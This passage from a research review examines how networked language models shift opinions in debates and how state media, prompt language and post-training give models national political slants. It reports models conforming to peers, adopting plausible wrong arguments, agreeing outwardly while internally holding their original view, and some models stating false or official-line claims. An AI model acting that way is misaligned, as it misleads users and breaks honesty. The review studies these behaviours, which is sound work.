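
Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, found something similar in larger networks. They assigned agents opinions on contested topics, from complete disagreement to complete agreement, and let them post arguments to their neighbors. When the prediction rule included a pull toward one opinion, specific to the model and the topic, the error in predicting the group's average opinion fell by up to 88 percent. Agents apparently drift from their assigned opinions toward that one. If researchers tell two copies of one model to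 argue for the north and the south, the copies may converge because both are pulled toward the same opinion. Two models trained on opposed corpora would probably be pulled toward different opinions, in which case the rule predicts a lasting gap between them.

Other studies report a good fit without hidden anchors. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) found that Friedkin and Johnsen's rule described ten-round discussions and predicted their later rounds, though better for some model families than others. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), He, Zhang and colleagues had groups of five copies of a model discuss what kind of person "Noah" is. DeepSeek V3 followed DeGroot's rule almost perfectly, while Mistral Large fitted it worst. They invented Noah so that the models would have no prior knowledge of him, which may be why simple averaging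 fitted so well. The prompt also told every agent to combine the others' messages with its own previous opinions, which is close to an instruction to average.

He and colleagues also ran a mixed group, which is closer to a discussion between differently trained models. DeepSeek started out strongly positive about Noah, GPT-4o mini positive, Qwen2.5 neutral, Mistral Large negative and Llama 3.3 strongly negative. Influence was very uneven, and much of it came from Qwen and Mistral, whose assigned opinions lay between the extremes. But the estimates were unstable. Qwen received 76 percent of DeepSeek's weight in the DeGroot version and none in the Friedkin-Johnsen version, where the agents' prompts also contained their first opinions. Each model had only one starting opinion, so the study can't show whether Qwen's influence came from the model itself or from its neutral position. It also doesn't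 test opinions learned from national corpora, since none contains a view on Noah.

Speaking order can also affect which model yields. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) estimated inertia and conformity separately for three models debating moral dilemmas. A model's previous verdict multiplied its odds of giving the same verdict again by 8.3 for GPT, 4.4 for Claude and 2.8 for Gemini. Hearing a verdict from another model in the same round multiplied the odds of giving that verdict by 9.2 for GPT and 5.2 for Gemini, but had almost no effect on Claude. Claude conformed more to verdicts from previous rounds, mainly when all the models answered at once.

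### How a slight lean becomes a consensus

In a large group, conformity can turn a weak individual preference into near-unanimity. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, adapts a model that physicists use for magnets. Each agent chooses between two answers, −1 and +1, and m is the group's average. In simplified form,

$$m(t+1) = \tanh\!\left[\frac{J\,m(t) + h}{T}\right].$$

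Here h is each agent's own lean, J is the strength of conformity multiplied by the number of peers an agent reads, and T is the sampling temperature, a setting whose higher values make a model's choice of words more random. The function tanh keeps the average between −1 and +1. Its slope near zero is 1, so the group's average settles near the individual lean if J/T is below 1. If J/T is above 1, each round amplifies the group's average.

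Suppose T is 1 and h is 0.05, so an agent on its own gives the northern answer 52.5 percent of the time. If J is 0.5, the group settles at about 55 percent. If J is 2, the group passes 95 percent by the sixth round and settles at about 98 percent, although no agent has learned anything.

Okawa tested this on questions without a correct answer, such as a choice between two neutral symbols or between Jane and John for a set of tasks. At low temperatures, groups of identical models soon became nearly unanimous, even when each agent's preference was weak. Higher temperatures prevented this, and in small groups the shift was gradual. A group of three that mixed GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek reached a weaker consensus than three copies of one model. Okawa estimated negative conformity for the GPT models, but in the moral debates GPT conformed most to earlier speakers. Conformity therefore probably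 depends on the task as well as the model.

The same mathematics can describe two national camps of equal size with opposite leans. J is again 2 and T is again 1. If the leans are 0.2 and −0.2, each model on its own prefers its side's answer 60 percent of the time. An even split is then unstable, and a chance imbalance in an early round grows until about 98 percent of all answers favor one side. If the leans are 1 and −1, each model on its own prefers its side's answer 88 percent of the time, and the split lasts. On this account, whether opposed models agree depends on how strong their training priors are compared with their conformity, and chance may decide which side wins.

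Larger groups don't seem to be safer. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured groups of 20 to 500 agents and found that the majority's influence stayed about the same or grew slightly with group size, while the effect of the agents' own bias tended to shrink. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that interaction could create a bias that the individual models lacked, or override one they had.

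### Delaying the loss of variety

A group of models can lose its range of opinions even when the models don't influence each other. To isolate the effect of influence, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, paired group discussions with solo runs in which the same agents read only their own earlier replies. Each run had 25 agents with assigned roles and opinions, all running on the same small Llama, Mistral or Qwen model. They discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or elections for ten rounds, starting with equal numbers on each side.

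On average, the variance in the solo agents' opinions fell by 44 percent, with most of the drop by the second round. Part of that drop may come from the prompts, since only the first one told agents to match the strength of their wording to their opinion. In 98 of 108 comparisons, the group ended with less variance than the solo agents. In 53 group runs, every agent that still took a side took the same one, even though the prompts told about half the agents to favor information that supported their existing beliefs.

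Amplification of the kind Okawa describes fits these results better than averaging or a shared anchor does. Averaging can't explain them, because a balanced group that averaged its opinions would end near neutral, and in 21 runs all 25 agents finished at the same extreme. A shared anchor doesn't fully explain them, because the solo agents became more moderate while the groups became more extreme.

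Fadel and colleagues tried three remedies. In one, each agent kept a private opinion separate from its public statements. In another, the agents reasoned from their assigned roles. The most successful removed names from the arguments, grouped them by side and let an agent change its position only if it moved the same way whichever side it read first. It also gave agents that had stopped changing an argument for the opposite side. Without a remedy, the groups lost half their variance after 2.8 rounds on average. Each remedy delayed this by about one round, as measured by the agents' public statements, but none prevented the collapse in most runs.

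A delay is useful if the debate is short. It would be safer to record each national model's answer before any of them reads another's, since more than 60 percent of the fall in the groups' variance over ten rounds had occurred by the second.

### What a fitted rule leaves out

The main reply to the influence view is that these rules contain only opinions, which may have changed because of a good argument. Consider two people estimating how often a coin lands heads. One has seen 27 heads in 30 tosses and the other 1 head in 10, so they start at 0.9 and 0.1. If they pool their tosses, they have 28 heads in 40, or 0.7. The two models in the DeGroot example also ended up at 0.7, and their weights could reflect either stubbornness or the amount of evidence on each side. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) shows algebraically that one step of a Bayesian-style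 belief update is exactly a Friedkin-Johnsen step.

When agents move outside the range of their starting estimates, the cause is just as ambiguous. If two agents begin at even odds and each finds independent evidence that raises its probability to 0.75, their combined evidence justifies 0.9. An analyst who saw only the numbers might infer a hidden anchor near 0.9 instead. Combined evidence is a less likely explanation in the medical runs, because every copy had the same list of symptoms.

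Researchers have to change the messages models receive to separate influence from evidence. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) gave models a peer's answer without its reasoning, or the reasoning without the final answer line. For Qwen3.5-9B, the answer alone multiplied the odds of choosing the peer's answer over the model's own by about 1.8, and the reasoning alone multiplied them by about 3.7. On questions about values, reasoning accounted for 66 to 70 percent of the combined effect in all three models tested. A description of the peer's track record also influenced every model more than the peer's professional status did, as expected if the models treat reliability as evidence.

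This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the influence view, in which only the others' answers matter. But Batra and colleagues also found that labelling a peer's text as the model's own earlier reply, without changing a word, raised the odds in favor of that text's answer by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7. The peers were copies of the same model, so the label was not evidence that the answer was more likely to be right.

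A model that responds to reasoning may not distinguish good reasoning from bad. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed models a wrong answer with various kinds of support. They had chosen the questions because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead on them.

| What the peer supplied with the wrong answer | GPT-4o adopted it | DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopted it | Qwen3-Plus adopted it |
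|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64% | 20% | 23% |
| Generic text that did not address the question | 78% | 12% | 36% |
| A plausible but wrong argument | 87% | 37% | 54% |

All three models adopted the wrong answer more often when shown a specific argument than when shown generic text, so content mattered. Generic text still made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the wrong answer, but it made DeepSeek less likely to do so.

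Hao and colleagues studied ordinary debates among five copies of GPT-4o and found that 37 percent of answers on disputed questions changed when the model reconsidered them alone. A rule fitted without this control could count such changes as influence. In another 487 cases, the model kept its answer both when it reconsidered alone and when it saw only its peers' answers, but adopted a peer's answer after reading the reasoning. The arguments therefore had an effect, but in these cases they introduced errors about as often as they corrected them. Of the 487 changes, 166 introduced an error, 146 corrected one, and the rest replaced one wrong answer with another.

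A model's explanation for changing its answer doesn't establish why it changed. Batra and colleagues interrupted models right after they had read their peers' messages and made them answer immediately. In 49 to 65 percent of the cases where debate changed an answer, the model gave the new answer before it had written any reasoning. The peers' arguments may still have caused the change, but the model's written justification often came afterwards. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined models' internal activations and found that agents that yielded to a majority still represented their original premise. A northern-trained model that accepts the southern account in a debate may therefore agree in its answer but not in its beliefs.

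The evidence supports a weaker version of the influence view, in which much of the influence on a model comes from arguments, but plausible wrong arguments can influence it too. This is a particular problem for national disputes, because each side's press and schoolbooks supply plausible arguments for its account, and a model can seldom check which are sound.

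## How far national corpora set today's models apart

The two models in the border dispute start at 0.9 and 0.1 because each learned from one country's press. Large American and Chinese developers instead draw on the public web, in many languages, and then adjust their models' answers in post-training. Two real models can therefore differ because of the text they learned from, the language of the question or the rules their developers added. In a debate, an opponent can answer an argument that a model picked up from a newspaper, and an experimenter can choose the language, but arguments may have no effect on answers that come from a developer's rules.

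### State media in the training text

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence that a government's control of its newspapers affects language models. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from China's central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping. They then searched for matching wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training set drawn from a public crawl of the web. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, shared long sequences of words with the state's articles. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia.

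The share was much higher for politics, reaching 24 percent among documents that mention the plenums of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Pages about soccer and the weather stayed near the overall rate. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most of the wording had spread to other pages. Training a model to predict text does not in itself discount these copies, although a careful reader would count a script and its copies as one report.

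Companies don't disclose their training sets, so the researchers tested whether commercial models had memorized phrases typical of state media. They gave each model the first ten words of 1,000 such phrases, each twenty words long. The GPT and Claude models they tested completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of them, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of the Chinese web in general.

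A third study, by Waight and colleagues, tested how such text changes a model's answers. They took Llama 2, an open model from Meta that had learned from relatively little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted articles, unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar topics and dates, or a random sample of other Chinese web pages. Each version then went through ordinary post-training in English. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to questions in Chinese about China were more favorable to the government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. The other two sets had a weaker effect in the same direction. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages both answered that it is, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted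 articles answered that "China is a democratic country".

This is good evidence that a national corpus can change a model's answers and that post-training doesn't automatically undo the change, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in a commercial model. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* warns that recently added documents influence a model more, and Llama received the Chinese articles near the end of its training. The 80 percent figure also measures how often an answer was more favorable, not how much more favorable it was.

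### One model, several national accounts

A model that draws mainly on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese should describe China's government more favorably in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues had nine research assistants compare pairs of GPT-3.5 answers without knowing which language each came from. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favorable to the government 75.3 percent of the time for questions about China, and about half the time for other questions. The difference also appeared with questions real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

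The researchers then extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its language. They posed about 134 questions per country, both in that language and in English. The less free a country's media, the more often the answer in its own language was more favorable to those in power than the English answer. This is a correlation, and people who write in some languages may like their governments more, regardless of censorship. Waight and colleagues don't consider any one of their six studies decisive, but argue that state control of the media best explains all of them.

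The models in the published study are now old, so the same team repeated the comparison on nine newer ones. According to *Model Audit*, all nine, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, answered questions about Chinese leaders and institutions more favorably in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed only a small difference on questions about China, because its English answers were already strongly favorable. With the language held constant, the odds that its answer was the more favorable one were about 40 times those of the average model. Comparing answers across languages can therefore miss the model whose answers are most favorable overall.

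*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the war in Ukraine. The models rated their agreement with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements in 112 languages, including Russian and Ukrainian. The score is the average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, so −100 is the most pro-Ukrainian result possible.

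| Language of the prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70 |
| Swedish | −54 |
| Russian | −45 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −43 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27 |

The scores correspond to real political divisions. Countries whose languages produced relatively more pro-Russian answers tended to view Russia more favorably (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries) and to give Ukraine less aid relative to the size of their economies (−0.71 across 41 donors). But the models leaned toward Ukraine in every language, including Russian. Two copies of one model, one answering in Russian and the other in Ukrainian, would start a debate on the same side but differ in how strongly they held that position. Some of the variation may not be political. A model that has seen little text in a language might give less definite ratings in it, which would bring the score closer to zero and look like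 a shift toward Russia. This could affect Sango but is unlikely to affect Mandarin or Russian.

### What post-training adds

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, reach a conclusion that seems to contradict Waight's. They compared seven open models before and after post-training, using short invented incidents between two countries. In one, a military aircraft from one country enters the other's airspace, and the other country shoots it down. The model had to choose which country had acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which had acted less justifiably. They swapped the countries' roles and used only scenarios in which the model usually chose the other country when the question changed from "more" to "less".

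Before post-training, six of the seven models were close to neutral toward China, and the seventh behaved so oddly that the researchers set it aside. After post-training, in English, the three Western models had moved against China and three of the four Chinese models had moved toward it. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed the most. The probability it gave to the answer that favored China rose from slightly below 0.5 to about 0.95. The French model Mistral ended at about 0.06.

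Those two figures probably overstate the gap between two debaters, though they are close to the 0.9 and 0.1 of the border dispute. Mistral's figure is unreliable because the model gave only 9 percent of its probability to either permitted answer in English. Qwen's figure fell to 0.70 when it could first write a sentence or two of reasoning, which is much less than a debater writes, and its actual choices were then almost evenly divided. Qwen was the only Chinese model that ended clearly on China's side, while 01.AI's Yi moved slightly the other way. With only seven models, the match between the developer's home region and the direction of the shift could be a coincidence.

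Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a model without post-training may score as neutral but have a preference that their test doesn't bring out. Such a model may have learned both countries' accounts, and post-training may then select one. Their data also suggest that the corpus matters, because all seven models leaned further toward China in Chinese than in English even before post-training. The average difference was 0.32 in log-odds, enough to raise a probability of 0.50 to about 0.58. The difference between languages was not reliably larger after post-training. The effect of language therefore seems to come mostly from pretraining, while much of the difference between developers seems to come from post-training.

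The test also left out Taiwan, Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, because its scenarios had to work for any two countries. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, asked about specific disputes instead. They gave five Chinese models, five American ones and Mistral statements on seven topics in English and Mandarin, and collected 19,712 answers. Each statement also appeared in reverse. For example, one version was that an American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and the other was the opposite. A model that agrees with both versions scores zero, so a tendency to agree isn't counted as an opinion. Scores run from −2 for the most pro-Chinese position to +2 for the most pro-American.

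The Chinese models averaged −0.75 and the American ones +0.12. All 11 scored lower in Mandarin, by 0.84 on average. Portuguese, the language of neither country, lowered the score by only about 0.12, so most of the shift in Mandarin isn't just an effect of leaving English. The developer's country and the language had nearly equal effects, and the two effects roughly added together. Combining the averages on that assumption gives these approximate positions:

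| Developer | Asked in English | Asked in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| American | +0.54 | −0.30 |
| Chinese | −0.33 | −1.16 |

An American model answering in Mandarin takes about the same position as a Chinese model answering in English. The gap between the two models is 1.70 when each uses its developer's language, but it falls to 0.87 when they debate in one language. Sharing a language may therefore remove about half the apparent national difference before either model makes an argument.

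These causes are hard to separate outside a controlled test. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* compared models' ratings of political figures and found that divisions between regions largely matched those between languages. A developer's location affects its training data, the languages it supports and its moderation rules. YandexGPT, for example, supports only Russian and English, so Russian texts may influence it more than they influence Claude, which supports all the UN's official languages.

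Language may also affect answers partly by suggesting who is asking. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, a study for the testing company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026) told models that they were working inside a company in a particular country. Some answered the same questions more favorably to China when the company was in mainland China than when it was in the United States. An experimenter who tells one debater that it serves a Beijing office and the other that it serves a Washington office may create part of the disagreement under study.

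### Refusals and official answers

Chinese law requires some of the differences between Chinese models and others. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe rules from 2023 that require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image. Companies must complete a security assessment before they release a service that could shape public opinion. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused to answer about 36 percent of the time, and another Chinese model, BaiChuan, refused 60 percent of the time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o never refused.

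The models refused somewhat more often in Chinese than in English, but the developer's country mattered much more than the language. Chinese models also refused much less often on 30 topics that people in China can discuss publicly. Both findings suggest that the models refused because of rules rather than a lack of Chinese text on the subject. ChatGLM, whose tested version predates the 2023 rules, refused only 10 percent of the questions, though its academic origins may also explain the low rate. Pan and Xu caution that their study can't prove that regulation caused the differences.

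When the Chinese models did answer, they sometimes gave false information. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. No country's history books contain that claim. A debate over it would set a model that identifies Liu correctly against one that either never learned who he was or was trained to avoid saying so.

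Pacheco, Cavalini and Comarela (2025), in *Echoes of Power*, found a more practical obstacle to debate. They asked ChatGPT and DeepSeek-R1 50 questions about world politics through the public websites. DeepSeek refused six, including whether Taiwan belongs to China. It sometimes began to answer, then replaced its text with a suggestion to change the subject, so the block seems to operate in the website rather than the model. DeepSeek answered some other sensitive questions, including whether China is a democracy. But when the researchers asked it to compare its answer with ChatGPT's, the text of ChatGPT's answer triggered the block. In a debate, a system with this kind of filter might be able to state its own view but not respond to its opponent's. Researchers can avoid the website's filter by running the open model themselves, but the model will still have whatever it learned in post-training.

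Refusals have since become less common. Ozerov asked current models hundreds of politically sensitive questions. DeepSeek's latest model still refused many of them, while other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed official positions. The six models with the strongest pro-China lean were all Chinese, but South Korea's Solar Pro 4 came next, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon ranked above the Chinese model MiMo V2.6 Pro. One Chinese model, GLM-5.3 Flash, answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights and listed the main areas of documented violations.

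A model that gives the official answer is a better subject for a debate experiment than one that refuses, because its opponent has a claim to challenge. But its commitment to that claim may be shallow. Ozerov found that Chinese models usually leaned less toward official positions when they ran inside software for coding agents. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that asserted there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps in China. Another developer's model, trained on that model's output, said the evidence showed "internment-type facilities". Training one model on another's output evidently doesn't always carry over the official line.

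The rules can also affect debates unrelated to China. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which some Chinese models answered questions about human rights or ethnic minorities in another country with China's official positions, sometimes without mentioning that country.

### Where models do not follow their home countries

In one study, American models and a Chinese model often departed from their own countries' votes at the United Nations. Chupilkin (2026), in *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, gave four models the texts of 5,555 General Assembly resolutions adopted since 1946 on which countries had divided, and asked them to support, oppose or abstain on the content alone, without representing any country. On 2,104 of the resolutions, the United States had voted no while China and Russia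 (or the Soviet Union) had voted yes. The American models supported most of these, while the Chinese model supported barely a third.

| Model | Supported, of all 5,555 resolutions | Supported, of the 2,104 that the US opposed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.3% | 96.1% |
| Gemini | 88.5% | 83.4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 77.8% | 65.2% |
| DeepSeek | 37.8% | 36.1% |

GPT-5 and DeepSeek each supported the resolutions that divided the great powers at almost the same rate as the other resolutions, so the two models differ mostly in how readily they vote yes on any resolution. Also testing each resolution with its demands reversed, as Guey's audit did with its statements, would have shown how much of this difference came from a habit of agreeing or disagreeing.

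Chupilkin also used a statistical method that accounts for how countries divided on each resolution. For votes since 2001, it placed GPT-5, Claude and Gemini closest to Russia among the five permanent members of the Security Council. DeepSeek was closest to France, and all four models were farthest from the United States. So the American models' frequent yes votes are not the only reason for their distance from American foreign policy.

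Chupilkin suggests that the models respond to widely shared principles in the text, while governments vote on the whole package and its strategic consequences. All four models supported a resolution on the right to food that passed by 187 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Its text includes the principle that hunger violates human dignity, but also provisions on trade, financing and technology transfer that a government might oppose. A model can endorse such a text without sharing China's or Russia's reasons. The experiment used only adopted resolutions and a single English prompt, so it can't show how the models would vote on failed proposals or when prompted in another language. It does show that a developer's nationality is a poor guide to a model's position on most of what the UN debates.

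The evidence on everyday values supports the same conclusion. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave six models a standard international survey of values such as attitudes to hierarchy and individualism. They asked the questions in English and in Chinese, and in each language they told the models to answer from an American perspective, from a Chinese perspective, or gave no such instruction. Two DeepSeek models were closer to American survey results than to Chinese ones in all six conditions, even when answering in Chinese from a Chinese perspective. The closest match to the Chinese results came from an American model, GPT-4.1, answering in Chinese. Luther and Brown had changed the questions to ask how "the average person" feels, so the answers may describe whom the models take to be average rather than any outlook of their own. Even so, if a Chinese model describes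 an average person who resembles an American, that is a sign of what it was trained on.

The obvious explanation is that the models share much of their training text. Developers everywhere use large crawls of the same web, in which English dominates and statements in favor of food, peace and human rights vastly outnumber statements against them. Nobody has tested this directly on commercial models, because their training sets are secret. Chupilkin also notes that post-training for agreeable answers could have the same effect on UN votes. If the explanation is right, real models are much closer to having a common prior than the two models in the border dispute. Each model's training text would also include the other side's account many times, so the model would be unlikely to give that account a probability of zero.

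American models have slants, but these don't consistently favor the United States. In Guey and colleagues' audit, the American models scored from −0.28 to +0.52, and none had an overall lean clearly different from neutral, while four of the five Chinese models did. Bladon and Bent found that the three Western models disfavored China least when the other country was the United States, the opposite of what a pro-American bias would produce. They did find one apparent case of bias toward a home country, in the French model Mistral, which favored France in French but disfavored it in English. Since this is one small model whose English results are unreliable, it shows at most that a model's lean can switch between languages.

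### Contested history

Almost all of these studies measure approval of governments and policies. There is less evidence on how models differ over contested historical facts, such as which army crossed a border first. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, gave models neutral descriptions of historical events along with the conflicting views of countries such as the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China. The models favored particular countries' narratives, and simple instructions to avoid bias helped little. The answers also changed when the researchers changed which country each view was attributed to, so the models were responding partly to whose view it was.

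Wikipedia's language editions seem a natural source of opposed histories because separate groups of volunteers write them, often from sources in their own language. An edition doesn't necessarily reflect the views of a government that uses its language, however. Pan and Xu recount that the Chinese government blocked individual pages of Chinese Wikipedia before banning the entire edition in 2015. The edition also provides only about 0.04 percent of the Chinese documents in CulturaX. A model trained on Chinese Wikipedia could therefore differ sharply from one trained on the Chinese web about the same event. To build opposed models, researchers would have to select text by who controls it as well as by language.

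### Topics on which the debaters start opposed

Guey and colleagues provide the clearest comparison by topic. The scores below are averages over English and Mandarin, with positive numbers for pro-American positions.

| Topic | American models | Chinese models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance of the dollar | −1.02 | −1.16 | 0.14 |
| Trade and tariffs | −0.39 | −0.77 | 0.38 |
| Technology and semiconductors | +0.87 | +0.03 | 0.84 |
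| Belt and Road Initiative | +0.23 | −0.72 | 0.95 |
| South China Sea | +0.14 | −0.94 | 1.08 |
| Xinjiang | +0.19 | −0.99 | 1.18 |
| Taiwan | +0.82 | −0.68 | 1.50 |

Taiwan is the only topic on which the Chinese and American models clearly take opposite sides. On Xinjiang, the South China Sea and the Belt and Road Initiative (China's program of building infrastructure abroad), the Chinese models take a side while the American ones are close to neutral on average. On technology, the American models take a side while the Chinese ones are close to neutral on average. On trade and the dollar, both groups lean toward the Chinese position, so a debate between them would begin with substantial agreement.

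Some of the Chinese averages also include many answers that took no side. ByteDance's Seed model stayed neutral or declined to answer about 80 percent of the time on the Belt and Road Initiative and 54 percent on Taiwan, and these answers count as zero. When it did take a side, it was more pro-Chinese than its average. A model that looks moderate by its average could therefore either decline to take a side in a debate or hold a firm position.

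Like Taiwan, China's political system and human rights record probably divide at least some pairs of models. According to *Model Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro described the Chinese system in English as "whole-process people's democracy". The detention of Uyghurs is an especially useful topic for a debate experiment because the models disagree about whether it happened as well as whether it was justified. GLM-5.3 Flash would be a poor choice to defend the official position on either subject, although it is also a Chinese model.

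Before the debate, a researcher who wants opposed debaters should therefore measure each model's position on the exact question, in the language the debate will use. On most international questions, the models' positions will be too close together, and the researcher will have to assign sides. But an assigned side is not a view the model learned in training, and Probine and colleagues found that models tend to drift away from assigned sides.

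## Whether models change position when no answer can be checked

An experimenter can't mark a model right or wrong on Taiwan's status, or on most of the other topics that divide American and Chinese models. Some of these questions, such as how important it is to promote human rights in China, have no correct answer. Others, such as which army crossed a border first, do have one, but nobody in the debate can look it up.

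The four views make different predictions about such debates. If rational debaters must agree, a model should move when it learns that an equally capable model disagrees, even if it hears no new argument. This prediction applies only to questions of fact, because Aumann's theorem is about the probabilities of events. If evidence can overcome different priors, models should move when the debate gives one of them information it lacked, and keep their positions when both already have the same information. If rational disagreement can last forever, models may stay apart after a full exchange of arguments, but neither should move in a direction it could have predicted. If models mostly follow influence, the result should depend on factors like who speaks first and how firmly each model sticks to its earlier answer.

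All four views are consistent with a debate in which no model changes position, since even Aumann's agents may each repeat a different estimate for many rounds. The conditions under which a model changes position are therefore more informative than how often it does so.

### Survey questions

Qian ran debates on 50 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys. Some debates were between copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, some between Terra and two other GPT-5.6 models, and some between Terra, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling. The models debated in pairs or in groups of three. Each model first chose an option and wrote a paragraph explaining its position. In pairs, the models then took turns replying, for four replies in total. With each reply, a model also labelled how far it agreed with the message it was answering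 and stated its current choice and position, which its opponent didn't see. Qian varied the tone by telling the models to look for common ground, telling them to attack every position including their own, or giving neither instruction.

| What Qian measured | Main result |
|---|---|
| The agreement label on each reply | "Strongly agree" on 71–96% of replies after friendly instructions and 10–19% after hostile ones |
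| Agreement in the text of the reply, as judged by Gemini 3.8 Flash | Matched the label on 82–92% of replies |
| Changes of choice from one turn to the next, in pairs | 4–5% of turns |
| The probability of a model's current choice, and its support for its own earlier statement | The choice stayed above 90% on average, while Qwen's support for its statement fell |
| The final choice compared with the first | The same in 92.2–96.6% of cases |

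The labels and the texts mostly match, so the tone instruction changed what the models wrote as well as how they labelled it. After hostile instructions, copies of Terra usually fell back to "leaning agree". Models in mixed pairs labelled 44 percent of their replies "leaning disagree", compared with 12 percent in debates between copies, but they changed their choices barely more often than the copies did.

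In the mixed pairs, about 5.5 percent of final choices differed from the first ones. Each debate has two final choices, so that is 11 changes per 100 debates. Whether this is a small effect depends on how often the models disagreed at the start, which Qian doesn't report, because two models that begin with the same answer have little reason to change it. Suppose every change ended a disagreement. Debate would then have settled more than half of the disagreements if the models disagreed at the start of 20 of those 100 debates, but fewer than a fifth if they disagreed at the start of 60.

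Models in mixed pairs with no tone instruction labelled 21 percent of their replies "leaning disagree". This is the nearest thing to a starting rate of disagreement, but it is a poor guide because the label refers to the opponent's message, not the survey question. In one debate, Terra and Inkling both completely rejected the idea that university matters more for boys than for girls, and argued only about details such as whether a university education is a human right.

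Qian's turn-by-turn counts allow a better estimate. When the opponent's last reply had leaned toward disagreement, models in mixed pairs changed their choice about 11 percent of the time, and models in all-GPT pairs a little over 20 percent. In most of these changes, the model explicitly conceded by labelling its own reply "strongly agree". Models that kept disagreeing changed their choice at most 3.1 percent of the time.

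Qian also privately instructed one model in each mixed pair, at a chosen turn, to argue against the conclusion of the message it was answering. The other model then labelled 76 percent of its replies "leaning disagree", compared with 26 percent in the same debates without the instruction. But it changed its choice in only 7.7 percent of cases, compared with 6.4 percent without the instruction. This is stronger evidence of stability than the overall totals, because all of these models faced opposition. One weakness is that the model could also see its challenger's original answer, which made the sudden objection less credible when the two answers had matched.

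Qwen and Inkling are open models, so Qian could read the probabilities they gave to each option. Once a model had stated an answer, the probability of that option barely changed from turn to turn. The large rise came between the question and the first reply. When Qwen had seen only the question, it gave the option it later chose an average probability of 46 percent. By its first reply, when it could also see its own answer, the average was 93 percent. Inkling's rose from 78 to 99 percent. Qian attributes the rise to the models having stated an answer, which would mean that inertia sets in before any argument. Part of the rise may have another cause, because Qian took these readings with reasoning switched off, whereas the models reasoned during the debates. An experimenter could test Qian's explanation by letting two models read each other's arguments before either commits to an answer.

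The models' support for their own reasons was less fixed. Qian asked Qwen and Inkling to rate their earlier statements from 1 to 7, once after the opponent's argument and once after meaningless filler of about the same length. When both sides were leaning toward disagreement, Qwen's average rating was 6.7 after the filler and 5.8 after the argument, roughly the difference between "completely agree" and "mostly agree". Forced opposition lowered it to 5.5. Inkling's rating hardly moved. The arguments affected Qwen, but not enough to change its answer, so a study that recorded only final choices would have missed the effect.

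Qian prints in full one case in which a model changed its choice, drawn at random from 11 similar cases. The change depended on the wording of the question. Terra had answered that homosexuality is "not a moral issue". Inkling objected that people who ask this question are usually passing judgment on gay people and their relationships, so the answer could sound evasive. Terra switched to "morally acceptable", although its moral view had hardly changed.

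Qian suggests that a model can seldom raise a point its opponent has missed when both have the same prompt and knowledge. This fits the view that shared evidence overcomes different priors, since these debates contained almost no new evidence. Models trained on opposed corpora should bring more new information to a debate, but no one has tested whether it would change their answers.

The questions included some national disputes, such as arms sales to Taiwan, freedom for Tibet, confidence in Xi Jinping and Ukraine's membership of NATO. Qian removed only questions that depend on an unnamed country, such as whether a statement describes "your country" well. But the published results combine all 50 questions, and Qwen was the only Chinese model. Every debate was in English, which tends to bring Chinese models closer to American positions.

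### Moral dilemmas

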